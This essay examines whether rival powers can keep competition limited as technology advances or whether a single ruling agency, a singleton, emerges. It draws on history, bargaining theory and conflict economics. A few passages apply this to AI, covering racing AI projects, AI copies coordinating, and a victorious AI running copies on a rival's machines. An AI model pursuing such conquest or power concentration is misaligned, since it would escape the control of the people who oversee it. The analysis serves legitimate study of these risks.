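# Can limited competition between powerful agents last as technology advances, or is a benevolent singleton needed?

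## The question and the possible outcomes

The Congress of Vienna, in 1814 and 1815, closed more than twenty years of nearly continuous war in Europe. The main victors over Napoleon (Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia) fixed borders that no one could lawfully change without the consent of the treaty's signatories. They agreed to meet to discuss common problems, and in 1818 they admitted defeated France as a fifth member. Historians call this arrangement the Concert of Europe. Its members kept competing for territory and influence, but within limits. When Belgium broke away from the Dutch kingdom in 1830, France had plans to annex parts of it, while Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted to reverse the secession. The powers compromised on an independent, neutral Belgium and did not fight each other over it.

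The encyclopedia entry *Concert of Europe* describes a shared acceptance of "restrained policies in pursuit of limited objectives". In the eighteenth century, little except a lack of means had held the powers back. Mueller, in *The Concert of Europe*, credits the Concert with preventing war between great powers from 1815 to 1854 and again from 1871 to 1914, and with keeping the Crimean War and the wars of Italian and German unification from becoming all-out wars. Historians disagree about how long the Concert lasted. Some think it fell apart as early as the 1820s, and nobody dates it past 1914.

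Over that century the same powers went from muskets and sailing ships to machine guns and steel battleships. The usual explanations of the breakdown are mostly political: the collapse of Ottoman power in the Balkans, the hardening of two rival alliances, nationalism, and leaders' sense that war was coming anyway. So the Concert does not prove that better weapons inevitably end restraint, but it does raise a more general question. Can several powerful rivals keep leaving each other alive and partly free to pursue what they value as their technology improves? If not, is a single ruling agency the only remedy, and would it have to be benevolent?

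### Agents, anarchy and limits

An *agent* is anything that holds resources and makes decisions in pursuit of its aims. States, firms, people and artificial minds are all agents. A group counts as one agent if its members act together reliably enough, so it can be hard to tell how many agents are competing. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how a rapid advance in AI might distribute power, assumes that agents with identical goals will coordinate well enough to count as one, as a million copies of a program would. The economist Hanson (1994), however, in *If Uploads Come First*, expected copies to differ in how well they cooperate. He wrote about uploads, which are human minds that run as software after a scan of the brain, and expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly.

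*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) uses the word *anarchy* for any situation in which rivals take what they can and guard what they have, and no higher authority makes rules for them. Hirshleifer regarded anarchy in this sense as a fragile spontaneous order, with regularities that an economist can study. A later book chapter with the same title (Hirshleifer, 2009) gives examples including struggles between states, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Modern states have law inside their borders, but their dealings with one another remain mostly anarchic. Hirshleifer used a different word, "amorphy", for situations where nobody can hold on to a resource at all, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

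Under anarchy, each contestant has to divide its effort between using what it has and fighting to keep it or get more. The two kinds of rivalry discussed here differ in how much of that effort goes to fighting. In *limited competition*, the parties restrain their aims or methods, so losers survive and everyone can spend resources on things other than winning. In *total competition*, spending on anything but competitive strength puts a party at a disadvantage, until little goes to anything else. For example, a country can afford opera houses and pensions only as long as a neighbour that buys extra tanks instead doesn't gain a decisive advantage.

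Competition between great powers can stay limited even when they go to war. The great powers that fought each other in the Crimean War all survived it. A world at peace can also be close to total competition, since two blocs might never fight and still spend nearly everything they have on weapons. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), arms races are costly even when they do not end in war.

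Limited competition differs from cooperation, although rivals may cooperate to keep it going. Cooperating parties work towards something together, while limited competitors may want incompatible things and may never have agreed on anything. Hoffman asks why stronger agents today don't simply take everything from weaker ones. He answers that conquest is expensive, that the most valuable thing the weaker party has is often its people, and that enslaving them destroys much of their value. This kind of restraint requires no goodwill, but it depends entirely on the facts that make conquest unprofitable, and technology can change those facts. Restraint might be more durable if it came from bounded aims, meaning goals that a limited amount of resources can nearly satisfy.

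Markets and elections are forms of competition that somebody set up for a purpose, with rules that somebody enforces. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, distinguishes competition that an actor institutes deliberately from competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves no one's purpose. The uncoordinated kind is the harder case because nobody is in a position to stop it.

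### Four outcomes

Starting from limited competition, things can go four ways.

1. Limited competition persists. Particular rivals may rise, decline or even disappear, but several remain, and they do not have to give up everything else in order to survive.
2. The rivals destroy themselves, and everyone else with them.
3. Competition becomes total. There are still agents, perhaps a great many of them, but what they do and what they are like depends almost entirely on what wins.
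4. One agency comes to rule. The usual name for this is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

The second outcome includes only extinctions that rivalry brings about, such as a nuclear arms race that ends in the use of the weapons. An asteroid strike doesn't count, because it could kill everyone even under a single government. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, contrasts sudden endings of this sort, a "bang", with a "whimper", in which life continues and grows more complex but gradually loses everything that people care about. The whimper is the worst form of the third outcome, and Bostrom imagines it as a world of minds that have either lost consciousness or do nothing but work.

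Competition has imposed large changes on humanity before. Assadi's example is farming. Farming fed more people on a given piece of land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies were larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the foragers they replaced, and Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen this path if they had been given the choice. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition shapes into something almost no one would have chosen. Such a future is not bad by definition. The spread of farming shows how competition can have this effect without anyone malicious causing it, though it was not total competition in the full sense, since farmers still had some time for festivals.

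The fourth outcome covers very different worlds. A singleton might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that the world's inhabitants hardly notice. Bostrom says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and that the great danger of creating one is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. It therefore matters a great deal whether the singleton is benevolent. Even if only a singleton could prevent the second and third outcomes, it would not follow that people should want whichever singleton they got.

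One of these outcomes can also lead to another. Rivals who see their margins shrinking may cut back on everything except strength, and Bostrom notes that they may do so merely because they expect to lose otherwise, long before anyone overruns them. Total competition can end in a war that kills everybody, or in a victory. Bostrom considers a general war for resources won by a coalition whose members can bind themselves permanently to the alliance. The result would in effect be a singleton, reached by a destructive and dangerous detour. Lesser catastrophes may also move the world toward a singleton by political means. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, both came out of world wars.

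Fear of the fourth outcome can by itself destroy the first. Hoffman describes how this would happen among AI projects. If one project believes it could gain control of everything, the others come to see their options as winning everything or getting nothing, rather than winning or coexisting tolerably. They then have reason to race even if they all think that project is too optimistic. Secrecy makes this worse, because each project must then allow for the most ambitious project it has not heard of.

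Moving back to limited competition is harder, and from extinction it is impossible. Hoffman holds that a singleton would almost certainly last, because it would have the motive and the means to suppress any rival. Bostrom makes the weaker claim that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies develop in the right way. If either is correct, limited competition is at a structural disadvantage, because it has to hold in every period, while extinction or a singleton needs to happen only once.

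The first and fourth outcomes are less distinct than the list suggests. Bostrom would count a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and even a universal, self-enforcing moral code. By this definition, rivals who built dependable limits on their own conduct might create a singleton without appointing a ruler. When a reader raised this problem, Hoffman conceded that the line between a fairly cooperative group of powers and a singleton is blurry. Some of the disagreement about whether a singleton is necessary is therefore about what the word means. Under any definition, the question remains whether separate powers, each able to leave the arrangement, can keep it going.

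### What "stable" means

Political scientists were arguing about the durability of such arrangements well before anyone applied the question to AI. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, defined the stability of an international system as the probability that it keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive and that large-scale war does not occur. An individual state would care more narrowly about its own chance of staying independent without having to fight for its survival. A stable system does not guarantee this, because a system of rivals may last for centuries while most of the original rivals vanish. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, set a more demanding test by asking when self-interest alone would secure the sovereignty of every state.

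The probability that an order will last has to be given for a specific time span. Let *p* be the chance that the order collapses in any one century, and suppose for simplicity that it stays the same. The chance of lasting *n* centuries is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10 per cent, the order will probably survive its first century, but its chance of lasting ten thousand years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, *p* would have to be about 0.1 per cent. One century without collapse does little to distinguish these cases, because it is the likely result in all of them.

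The risk need not stay constant. If it were 10 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the order would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. A small risk in each period makes eventual failure certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. The answer therefore depends mostly on whether new technology lowers or raises the risk.

Deutsch and Singer found the same difference between the short run and the long run. They argued that a system with more independent powers is calmer, partly because each power has less attention to spare for a quarrel with any other. But in their model, even a system of many powers eventually destroys itself, though more slowly than a system of two. They cited Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They hoped a world of many powers would allow time to look for a more dependable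 basis for order. In a footnote, they also excluded radical changes in weapons, which a question about advancing technology has to consider.

Calendar years may also be the wrong measure of how long an order can last. Its survival depends on how many decisions, inventions and generations it has to withstand, and these could come much faster than they do now. One of Hanson's examples is an upload in a body seven millimetres tall that moves and thinks about 260 times as fast as a human. A society of such minds would experience ten thousand years in about 38 calendar years. Bostrom similarly warns that the "long run" over which competition takes effect could be quite short if minds can reproduce by copying.

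### Where the question came from

In its present form, the question goes back to Hanson's papers of the 1990s. In the 1994 paper, Hanson began by observing that an upload's copy needs no childhood or schooling. Anyone who could afford the hardware could add skilled workers at once, wages would fall, and the copies that multiplied would be those of people willing to work hard for little pay. Darwinian selection of human values, which Hanson thought had lately been too slow to keep up with a changing world, would become a powerful force again. Hanson still argued that total wealth would rise, that everyone could be better off, and that taxing uploads would be better than banning them.

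Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied selection to the settlement of space. He argued that if colonists vary in what they want, colonies decide for themselves, and whoever reaches an empty star system first keeps it, then the leading edge will eventually consist of those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever the first settlers wanted. Hanson was responding to astronomers, including Carl Sagan and William Newman, who had used selection to reach the opposite conclusion. Sagan and Newman had argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so those that live long enough to settle the galaxy will already be able to live with others in mutual respect. The two sides disagree about whether self-destruction or the race for resources has more effect on what survives, and the disagreement continues.

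Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*, which circulated as a draft in May 2001 and was published in 2004, argues that if unrestrained competition would by default eliminate what people value, only a singleton could prevent it. Bostrom did not claim to know that the condition holds. In a 2006 paper on singletons, which grew out of informal remarks from 2002, he put the chance that one will eventually form at more than 50%. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi has since argued that a world government could stop competitive pressure from deciding the future, but that in principle so could strong coordination among separate powers, or a defensive advantage large enough for each community to ignore its neighbours.

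Progress in AI has made this question more pressing. In Hanson's 1994 scenario, brain scans produced human-like minds before anyone could program one. AI has instead moved far ahead of brain emulation, but AI systems can also be copied cheaply and instantly, which is the feature that drove the argument. Hoffman adds that the winner of a conflict between AIs could run copies of itself on the loser's machines, which would remove one of the oldest reasons for leaving a weaker rival alone.

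## Bounded aims and why they may not keep the peace

Even if conquest becomes easy, rivals with bounded aims may leave each other alone because they have little use for more than they already own. Economists describe an agent's aims with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each amount of resources according to how much the agent values having it. When the outcome is uncertain, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Three shapes of utility function are enough to show how aims differ, with *x* standing for units of resources.

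- **Linear:** *u*(*x*) = *x*. The thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, so the agent's aims are unbounded.
- **Square root:** *u*(*x*) = √*x*. Every extra unit is worth something, but less than the one before. Doubling the agent's utility takes four times the resources.
- **Satiated at 30:** utility rises steadily from 0 to 1 as holdings grow from nothing to 30 units, and stays at 1 however much more the agent gets.

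Bounded aims differ from bounded methods, which are limits on what an agent will do to get what it wants. A chess player may want to win every tournament forever yet never consider poisoning an opponent. A pretender who wants one throne and nothing else may murder every other claimant. Bounded aims can also be incompatible, as when two pretenders want the same throne, or when two agents each need 60 units of a resource and only 100 exist.

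### When an attack pays

Suppose A and B each hold 50 units. If A attacks, it wins with probability 0.7. The war destroys 20 units, the winner keeps the other 80, and the loser gets nothing.

When the odds and spoils are the same, A's choice depends on its utility function. If its utility is linear, A attacks, because 0.7 × 80 = 56, which is more than the 50 it has. If its utility is the square root of what it has, A stays at home, because 0.7 × √80 is about 6.26 and √50 is about 7.07. If A is satiated at 30, it also stays at home, because it already has a utility of 1 and a war would give it only a 0.7 chance of keeping that.

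Now suppose that B will attack next year with probability *q*, and that by then B would win with probability 0.9. If the satiated A waits, it loses everything only if B attacks and wins, so its expected utility is 1 − 0.9*q*. Striking now gives it 0.7, so striking is better if *q* is greater than one third.

| A's aims | Utility of keeping 50 units | Expected utility of attacking | A strikes first if the chance of B's attack exceeds |
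|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 | 56 | (attacks anyway) |
| Square root | 7.07 | 6.26 | 13% |
| Satiated at 30 | 1 | 0.7 | 33% |

This can happen even if B is not hostile. If B is also satiated at 30, attacking next year would give it 0.9, while leaving A alone would give it 1, so it has no wish to attack. But if A is too unsure of B, it strikes anyway, and the two go to war even though neither wants anything the other has.

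The table shows that satiation makes A more patient, but it also makes A indifferent to waste. A linear agent cares that war destroys 20 units, whereas a satiated one cares only that at least 30 are left. Even if war destroyed 70 of the 100 units, the satiated A would still strike at the same level of fear.

The danger doesn't have to be immediate either. If B's chance of attacking is only 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one attack within eight years is about 34 per cent. An A that cares only about being safe at the end of those eight years would do slightly better to strike now. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) points out that concern for the future can encourage fighting, although people often expect it to encourage cooperation. In the short run, the destruction caused by fighting and a dislike of risk favour a settlement. But a victory can improve the winner's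 position for a long time, which a series of short-run settlements does not, so an agent that cares enough about the future may prefer to fight.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call a version of this problem the *security dilemma*. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies, whether or not Britain intended to.

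Jervis begins from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would like that best. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who suspects that someone else will leave has reason to leave first, and voicing the suspicion only makes the others more nervous. Jervis found real officials reasoning this way. In a 1903 memorandum, British army officials compared the possible outcomes of railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built a line, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, both would waste money but neither would gain an advantage. The officials favoured building and didn't mention the possibility that neither side would build.

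States have more reasons to distrust each other than the hunters do. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors to stay content. It may also want to control land outside its borders, to secure supplies in wartime or to keep enemies at a distance, and the new land then needs protecting too. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the generals found a new region to guard because it supposedly protected the gateways to India, and that these gateways were "getting further and further away from India."

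In this way bounded final aims can produce an open-ended demand for security. The satiated A needs only 30 of its 50 units, but its chance of keeping those 30 can nearly always be a little higher. It has no better use for the other 20, so it may as well spend them all on arms, and it would do the same with another 20. Jervis notes that the security dilemma is milder when a state has pressing needs at home, because arming then diverts resources from those needs. A fully satiated agent has no such needs. It will stop arming only if its wish for safety is also bounded, so that it is content with, say, a 99 per cent chance of survival, or if it realises that its arms are frightening B into arming as well.

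How much safety an agent demands also depends on how vulnerable it is. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and Austria were both satisfied powers and members of the Concert of Europe. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would spread to its own subjects. Its chancellor, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states, a claim British leaders rejected. In Jervis's account, Austria, unlike Britain, had to threaten or harm others to protect itself.

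Arming also uses up the resources it is meant to protect. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In the example, if A had to spend more than 29 of its 50 units on arms to be perfectly safe, it would have fewer than 21 left and would prefer a 0.7 chance of being rid of B. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) describes a feedback loop in which arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to the state that arms, so its rival has more to fear from it and must also arm more heavily.

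### Why rivals miss the better bargain

Fear and greed are not enough to explain war, because war wastes resources that the two sides could have shared. This is the central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). If A and B both value resources linearly, war is worth 56 units to A and 0.3 × 80 = 24 to B, for a total of 80, while peace leaves 100 to divide. Both do better than war under any split that gives A between 56 and 76 units, so B could avoid war by giving A a little over six units.

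In general, let *p* be A's probability of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be each side's cost of war as a fraction of what is at stake. Two agents with linear utility both prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, which Fearon calls the *bargaining range*. Dislike of risk widens this range. In the example, it runs from about 39 to 93 units if both agents have square-root utility, and from 21 to 91 if both are satiated at 30. The existing split of 50 each lies inside both ranges, so neither side has to negotiate. This is the best formal argument that bounded aims favour peace.

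Fearon doubts that rational states fight because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided, at least as a general explanation. States can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, or in principle take turns or draw lots. That leaves two main causes of war.

One is private information, combined with reasons to misrepresent it. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, A demands at least 56 units and B at least 48, and no split of 100 satisfies both. They could resolve the disagreement by comparing what they know, but each would gain from exaggerating its strength, and sometimes from hiding it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it could not prove this to the Russians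 without risking the plan its chances depended on.

A satisfied agent cannot reassure its neighbours just by saying it is satisfied, because an agent with unbounded aims has every reason to say the same. Statements of resolve have the same weakness. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to give it whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its threats more believable by taking a step it would avoid if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops, but that may itself bring war closer.

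The other cause is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even between agents that know everything about each other. In Fearon's example, each of two gunslingers would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help as they do in trade, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

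Preventive war has a similar structure. In the worked example, A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 this year to 0.1 next year. Even if A is certain that B will not attack, B can still threaten war next year and demand a new division. Since a 0.1 chance of victory is worth only 3 units to the satiated A, B could demand 97 of the 100 units and A would do best to give in. If A expects this, it will strike now because, as Fearon puts it, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". B would gladly promise this year to leave the division at 50 each, but nobody could hold it to that promise.

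In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and consider dividing the disputed resources in the same proportion. The weaker country may still refuse, because the stronger one could use its 60 per cent share to make fresh demands. Powell finds that preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over sources of future power, such as strategic territory, share a cause, which is that a large and rapid shift in the balance of power makes present promises unreliable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to states developing superintelligence. It concludes that the risk of war before one of them succeeds is significant, more because of commitment problems than private information.

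Fearon's model assumes that each state always wants a larger share. If B were satiated at 30 units and A could be sure B would stay that way, B would have no use for 97 units and A would have no reason to strike. Bounded aims can therefore remove the motive for preventive war, but only if each side knows the other is satiated and can count on that to last. B's desire for security must also be bounded, or B might demand most of A's resources to make itself safe.

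### Does prosperity satiate people?

If limited resources can satisfy people, economic growth should make them more peaceful. In a 2023 paper on growth and civil war, which Assadi quotes, Ben Garfinkel (not the economist Garfinkel cited above) argues that it does. Growth makes neighbours more tempting to rob, but it also makes people care less about each additional dollar. Garfinkel uses empirical evidence to argue that people become satiated quickly enough for the second effect to outweigh the first.

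The worked example shows why the speed of satiation matters. If the economy had 40 units instead of 100, A and B would hold 20 each and a victor would keep 32. The A that is satiated at 30 would then have a utility of only two thirds, so it would attack for a 0.7 chance of full satisfaction. At 100 units it has no wish to attack, so growth makes it peaceful. Multiplying every amount by the same number doesn't change the choices of the other two versions of A, so at any level of wealth the linear A attacks and the square-root A never attacks for gain.

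Assadi describes human utility as generally logarithmic in wealth or even flatter, which would put people on the peaceful side of this line. With logarithmic utility, the same percentage increase in wealth always adds the same satisfaction, so going from 50 to 80 is worth no more than going from 500 to 800. Falling into destitution, however, is a greater loss for the richer person. As everyone grows richer, the potential gain from fighting therefore stays the same while the potential loss increases.

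Some evidence links prosperity to peace. In *Civil War*, a survey of economic research, Blattman and Miguel report that low incomes and slow growth are both robustly linked to civil war. But civil wars also make countries poor, so the link does not by itself show that wealth makes people more peaceful. It is even weaker evidence about great powers, which were far richer in 1914 than in 1815 and still went to war. *The puzzle of war*, an essay on Fearon's theory, suggests that large wars between states have become rarer partly because people value life more, though it also credits nuclear deterrence.

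Assadi replies to Garfinkel that rapid satiation is a contingent fact about modern human psychology. Garfinkel's argument depends on the utility functions of whoever makes the decisions, and those could change. This seems right, and it seriously weakens a long-run case for peace. Intelligent or powerful agents need not tire of resources, and selection could favour those that don't. Garfinkel's argument also covers only what people want for themselves. A ruler whose personal wants are met may still want to convert every unbeliever, and greater wealth makes that more feasible.

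### One agent with unbounded aims

A single unbounded agent need not end the peace immediately, because agents with bounded aims can give it resources they don't need. If A's utility is linear in resources and B is satiated at 30 units, B can give A the roughly six units needed to make war unattractive without losing any utility.

But A can use what it receives to improve its chance of winning a war. If the extra units raise that chance to 0.9, war becomes worth 72 units to A. B must then hand over enough to leave itself with at most 28, which is less than it needs. Powell cites Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 as an example of bargaining over something that affects future bargaining power. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s, partly because they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. As Britain learned more, it became less willing to concede more. Days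 before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's aims in the east: "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Better information made war more likely in this case because it showed that the two sides' aims were incompatible.

An unbounded agent also damages relations among the others, since they may not know which agent is unbounded. Suppose the satiated agent A has four neighbours, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being unbounded. The chance that at least one is unbounded is about 34 per cent. A cannot sensibly attack all four, so it arms against all four, and the harmless ones see a neighbour building up its forces for no stated reason. In an arms race, the agent that wants resources only for more power determines how fast the others must arm, unless they find some other protection.

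They may be able to combine against it, as the European powers did against Napoleon. This is easier if they can safely wait until they are sure who the aggressor is, as Britain could and Austria could not. Poor odds can also deter an aggressor. The linear A in the original example attacks only because it wins with probability 0.7. Below 0.625, war would be worth less to it than the 50 units it already has, so it would not attack, though it would be just as greedy. Peace with such an agent depends on how much is lost in fighting and on decisiveness, which is how much an advantage in force increases success.

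## When rivals coexist and when one absorbs the rest

In the example above, A's 0.7 chance of victory was simply given. Economists who model conflict usually derive such a chance from the resources on each side, using a formula called a *contest function*:

*p* = *x*<sup>γ</sup> / (*x*<sup>γ</sup> + *y*<sup>γ</sup>)

One side commits *x* units of resources to the fight, its rival commits *y*, and *p* is the probability that the first side wins. The odds that the first side wins are (*x*/*y*)<sup>γ</sup> to 1, where the exponent γ is called decisiveness. If a side commits one and a half times as much as its rival, its odds of winning are about 1.2 to 1 when γ is 0.5, 1.5 to 1 when γ is 1, and 2.25 to 1 when γ is 2. As γ approaches zero, each side's chance of winning approaches 50%, whatever resources they commit. When γ is very high, the side that commits more almost always wins.

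Suppose two sides hold 60 and 40 units, and the winner takes all 100.

| Decisiveness (γ) | Richer side's chance of winning | Richer side expects | Poorer side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| 1 | 60% | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 69.2 | 30.8 |
| 5 | 88% | 88.4 | 11.6 |

If γ is 2, a richer side with linear utility wants war, because it expects to end up with 69.2 units and now has 60. If γ is 0.5, it expects only 55 and prefers peace, but the poorer side wants to fight because it is risking 40 units for a 45 per cent chance of 100. The dividing line is γ = 1 for any unequal pair. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, call a contest "rich rewarding" above that line and "poor rewarding" below it.

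Decisiveness can be thought of as the absence of luck. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a derivation in which each side's performance in battle equals its arms multiplied by a random factor, and γ is higher when that factor varies less. They also remark that they knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions. This is a serious gap, because much of what follows depends on whether γ is above or below 1, and nobody can look up its value for a given period or kind of weapon.

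### When success feeds on success

So far we have assumed that each side puts all its resources into war, but in reality it also has to produce something. The survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas includes a simple model of this choice, which goes back to Hirshleifer. Two sides each divide their resources between arms and production, then compete for their combined output. If they are equally productive and their resources are not too unequal, each puts γ/(1 + γ) of the *average* holding into arms. With holdings of 60 and 40 and γ = 1, each side puts 25 units into arms. That leaves 35 + 15 = 50 units of output, and since the sides are equally armed, each expects half.

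The poorer side in a conflict can do just as well as the richer one, a result Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. The poorer side puts a larger fraction of its resources into fighting because it has more to gain from taking the other side's output than from adding to its own. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* shows that at γ = 1 the two sides do equally well as long as the richer side has less than three times the poorer side's resources. Beyond that, the poorer side spends everything on arms and still falls behind.

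The same formula shows how coexistence can become miserable even if neither side conquers the other. Together, the two sides spend half of all resources on arms if γ is 1, two thirds if γ is 2 and 90 per cent if γ is 9.

In that model, though, the sides fight only over output. If they fight over territory or other productive resources, this year's winner has more to fight with next year. Suppose both sides always put the same fraction of their territory into fighting, and the contest function determines how territory is divided after each round. If γ is 2, a side that starts with 60 per cent will have 69 per cent after one round, then 84, 96 and 99.8. If γ is 0.5, a side with the same starting share will fall to 55 per cent, then 52.5, then 51.3.

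Because of this feedback, Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, expects hegemony in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low. He also had in mind lawsuits, strikes and struggles over redistribution, which the same mathematics can describe. According to his 1995 paper, anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and incomes stay above a *viability minimum*, the least a contestant can survive on. According to Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hirshleifer's mixture of fighting and production breaks down abruptly at some level of decisiveness above one.

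The simpler model of contested output illustrates the second condition. With an average holding of 50, each side ends up with 50/(1 + γ). If each needs 30 to survive, both can survive only if γ is at most about 0.67. If they were twice as rich, both could survive with γ as high as 2.33. Richer rivals can waste more resources on each other and still survive, but in a contest over territory, wealth would not stop the feedback.

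Hausken reaches the opposite conclusion about high decisiveness by dropping Hirshleifer's assumption that each contestant acts as a single agent. Hausken's contestants are groups whose members would each prefer to leave the fighting to someone else. Fighting and production can then coexist even when γ is well above one, though as γ rises the balance becomes easier to upset and fewer groups can survive. This suggests that human rivals survive partly because they are bad at mobilising their members. Contestants whose members cooperated perfectly, as Hoffman expects identical copies of a program to do, would lose that protection.

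### A different way of counting strength

The formula above depends on the ratio of forces, so a side with no arms is certain to lose to an enemy with a single gun. Complete disarmament therefore can't be an equilibrium, because either side could take everything by arming itself slightly. An alternative formula depends on the *difference* between forces, so 10 units against none gives the same odds as 100 against 90. In a 1992 model by Skaperdas that Caruso summarises, both sides can disarm completely under this kind of formula, provided small increases in arms don't change the odds much. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, Ewerhart (2021) finds that the difference formula leads to peace, submission, insurgency or war, depending on the circumstances, and that advances in weaponry are an important driver of conflict and, less often, of its resolution.

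The difference formula can also produce hegemony without conquest. Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, models a society of competing families. Each generation inherits some power, loses part of it to depreciation and invests to build more before the families compete for a prize. Competition can keep power equal in small societies, but in sufficiently large ones, power ends up with one or a few families. The weaker families stop investing because they are too far behind for further investment to be worthwhile.

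The most common difference formula suggests why the number of rivals matters. An extra unit of power raises a contestant's chance of winning, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. Two equal rivals are already at that point, so whoever pulls ahead gains less from each further unit. Ten equal rivals each have a chance of 0.1, and if one reaches 0.2, another unit of power raises its chance almost twice as much as before. Deutsch and Singer thought that adding powers to a system made it calmer, whereas in Papazyan's model adding competitors eventually makes equality unstable. That model, however, describes competition within a society, not war between states.

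### Three or more rulers

Dziubiński and colleagues ask what happens when there are more than two rulers and they look ahead. The rulers control kingdoms on a map and want as many resources as possible. The model picks a ruler at random, who either attacks a neighbour or stays at peace. The loser of a fight disappears, and the winner takes over its kingdom, resources and borders. A victorious attacker may keep attacking. The game ends when every surviving ruler chooses peace.

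A ruler with two rivals can attack them one after the other, or wait for them to fight each other and then face the winner. The better choice depends on γ. The table covers three neighbours that hold 50, 30 and 20 units. It gives each one's expected holdings if it fights to the end, attacking its rivals in the better order. Because the total is 100, these numbers are also each one's percentage chance of becoming the hegemon.

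| Ruler's holdings | γ = 2, attack both now | γ = 2, wait and fight the winner | γ = 0.5, attack both now | γ = 0.5, wait and fight the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.8 | 50.0 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 34.6 | 15.5 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| 20 | 15.4 | 5.9 | 23.4 | 33.3 |

When γ is above 1, attacking immediately is always better than waiting. The attacker fights its rivals while they are separate, and if it wins the first war, it has more resources for the second. It should start with the weaker rival. Waiting is better when γ is below 1, because an enemy's size then adds more to the gains from winning than to the danger of fighting. If the attacker has to fight both rivals anyway, it should start with the richer one.

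The ruler with 20 units would do best if nobody fought, because war leaves it with an expected 15.4 units when γ is 2. But the ruler with 50 units expects to gain almost 23 by attacking everyone, so peace isn't an option. The weak ruler therefore attacks, since it expects 15.4 units if it does and only 5.9 if it doesn't.

Dziubiński and colleagues prove that this generalises. If γ is above 1, every kingdom can be reached from every other, and at least three rulers remain, then all of them try to fight to the finish and the outcome is always hegemony. The proof starts from the richest ruler, who can always order its attacks so that it is stronger than each opponent it meets, and so would gain from a campaign even if everyone else were passive. The chance that the others will attack makes the campaign more urgent. They know the campaign is coming, so none of them can safely wait. This resembles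 the security dilemma, except that the fear is well founded, because at least one ruler does want to conquer everyone.

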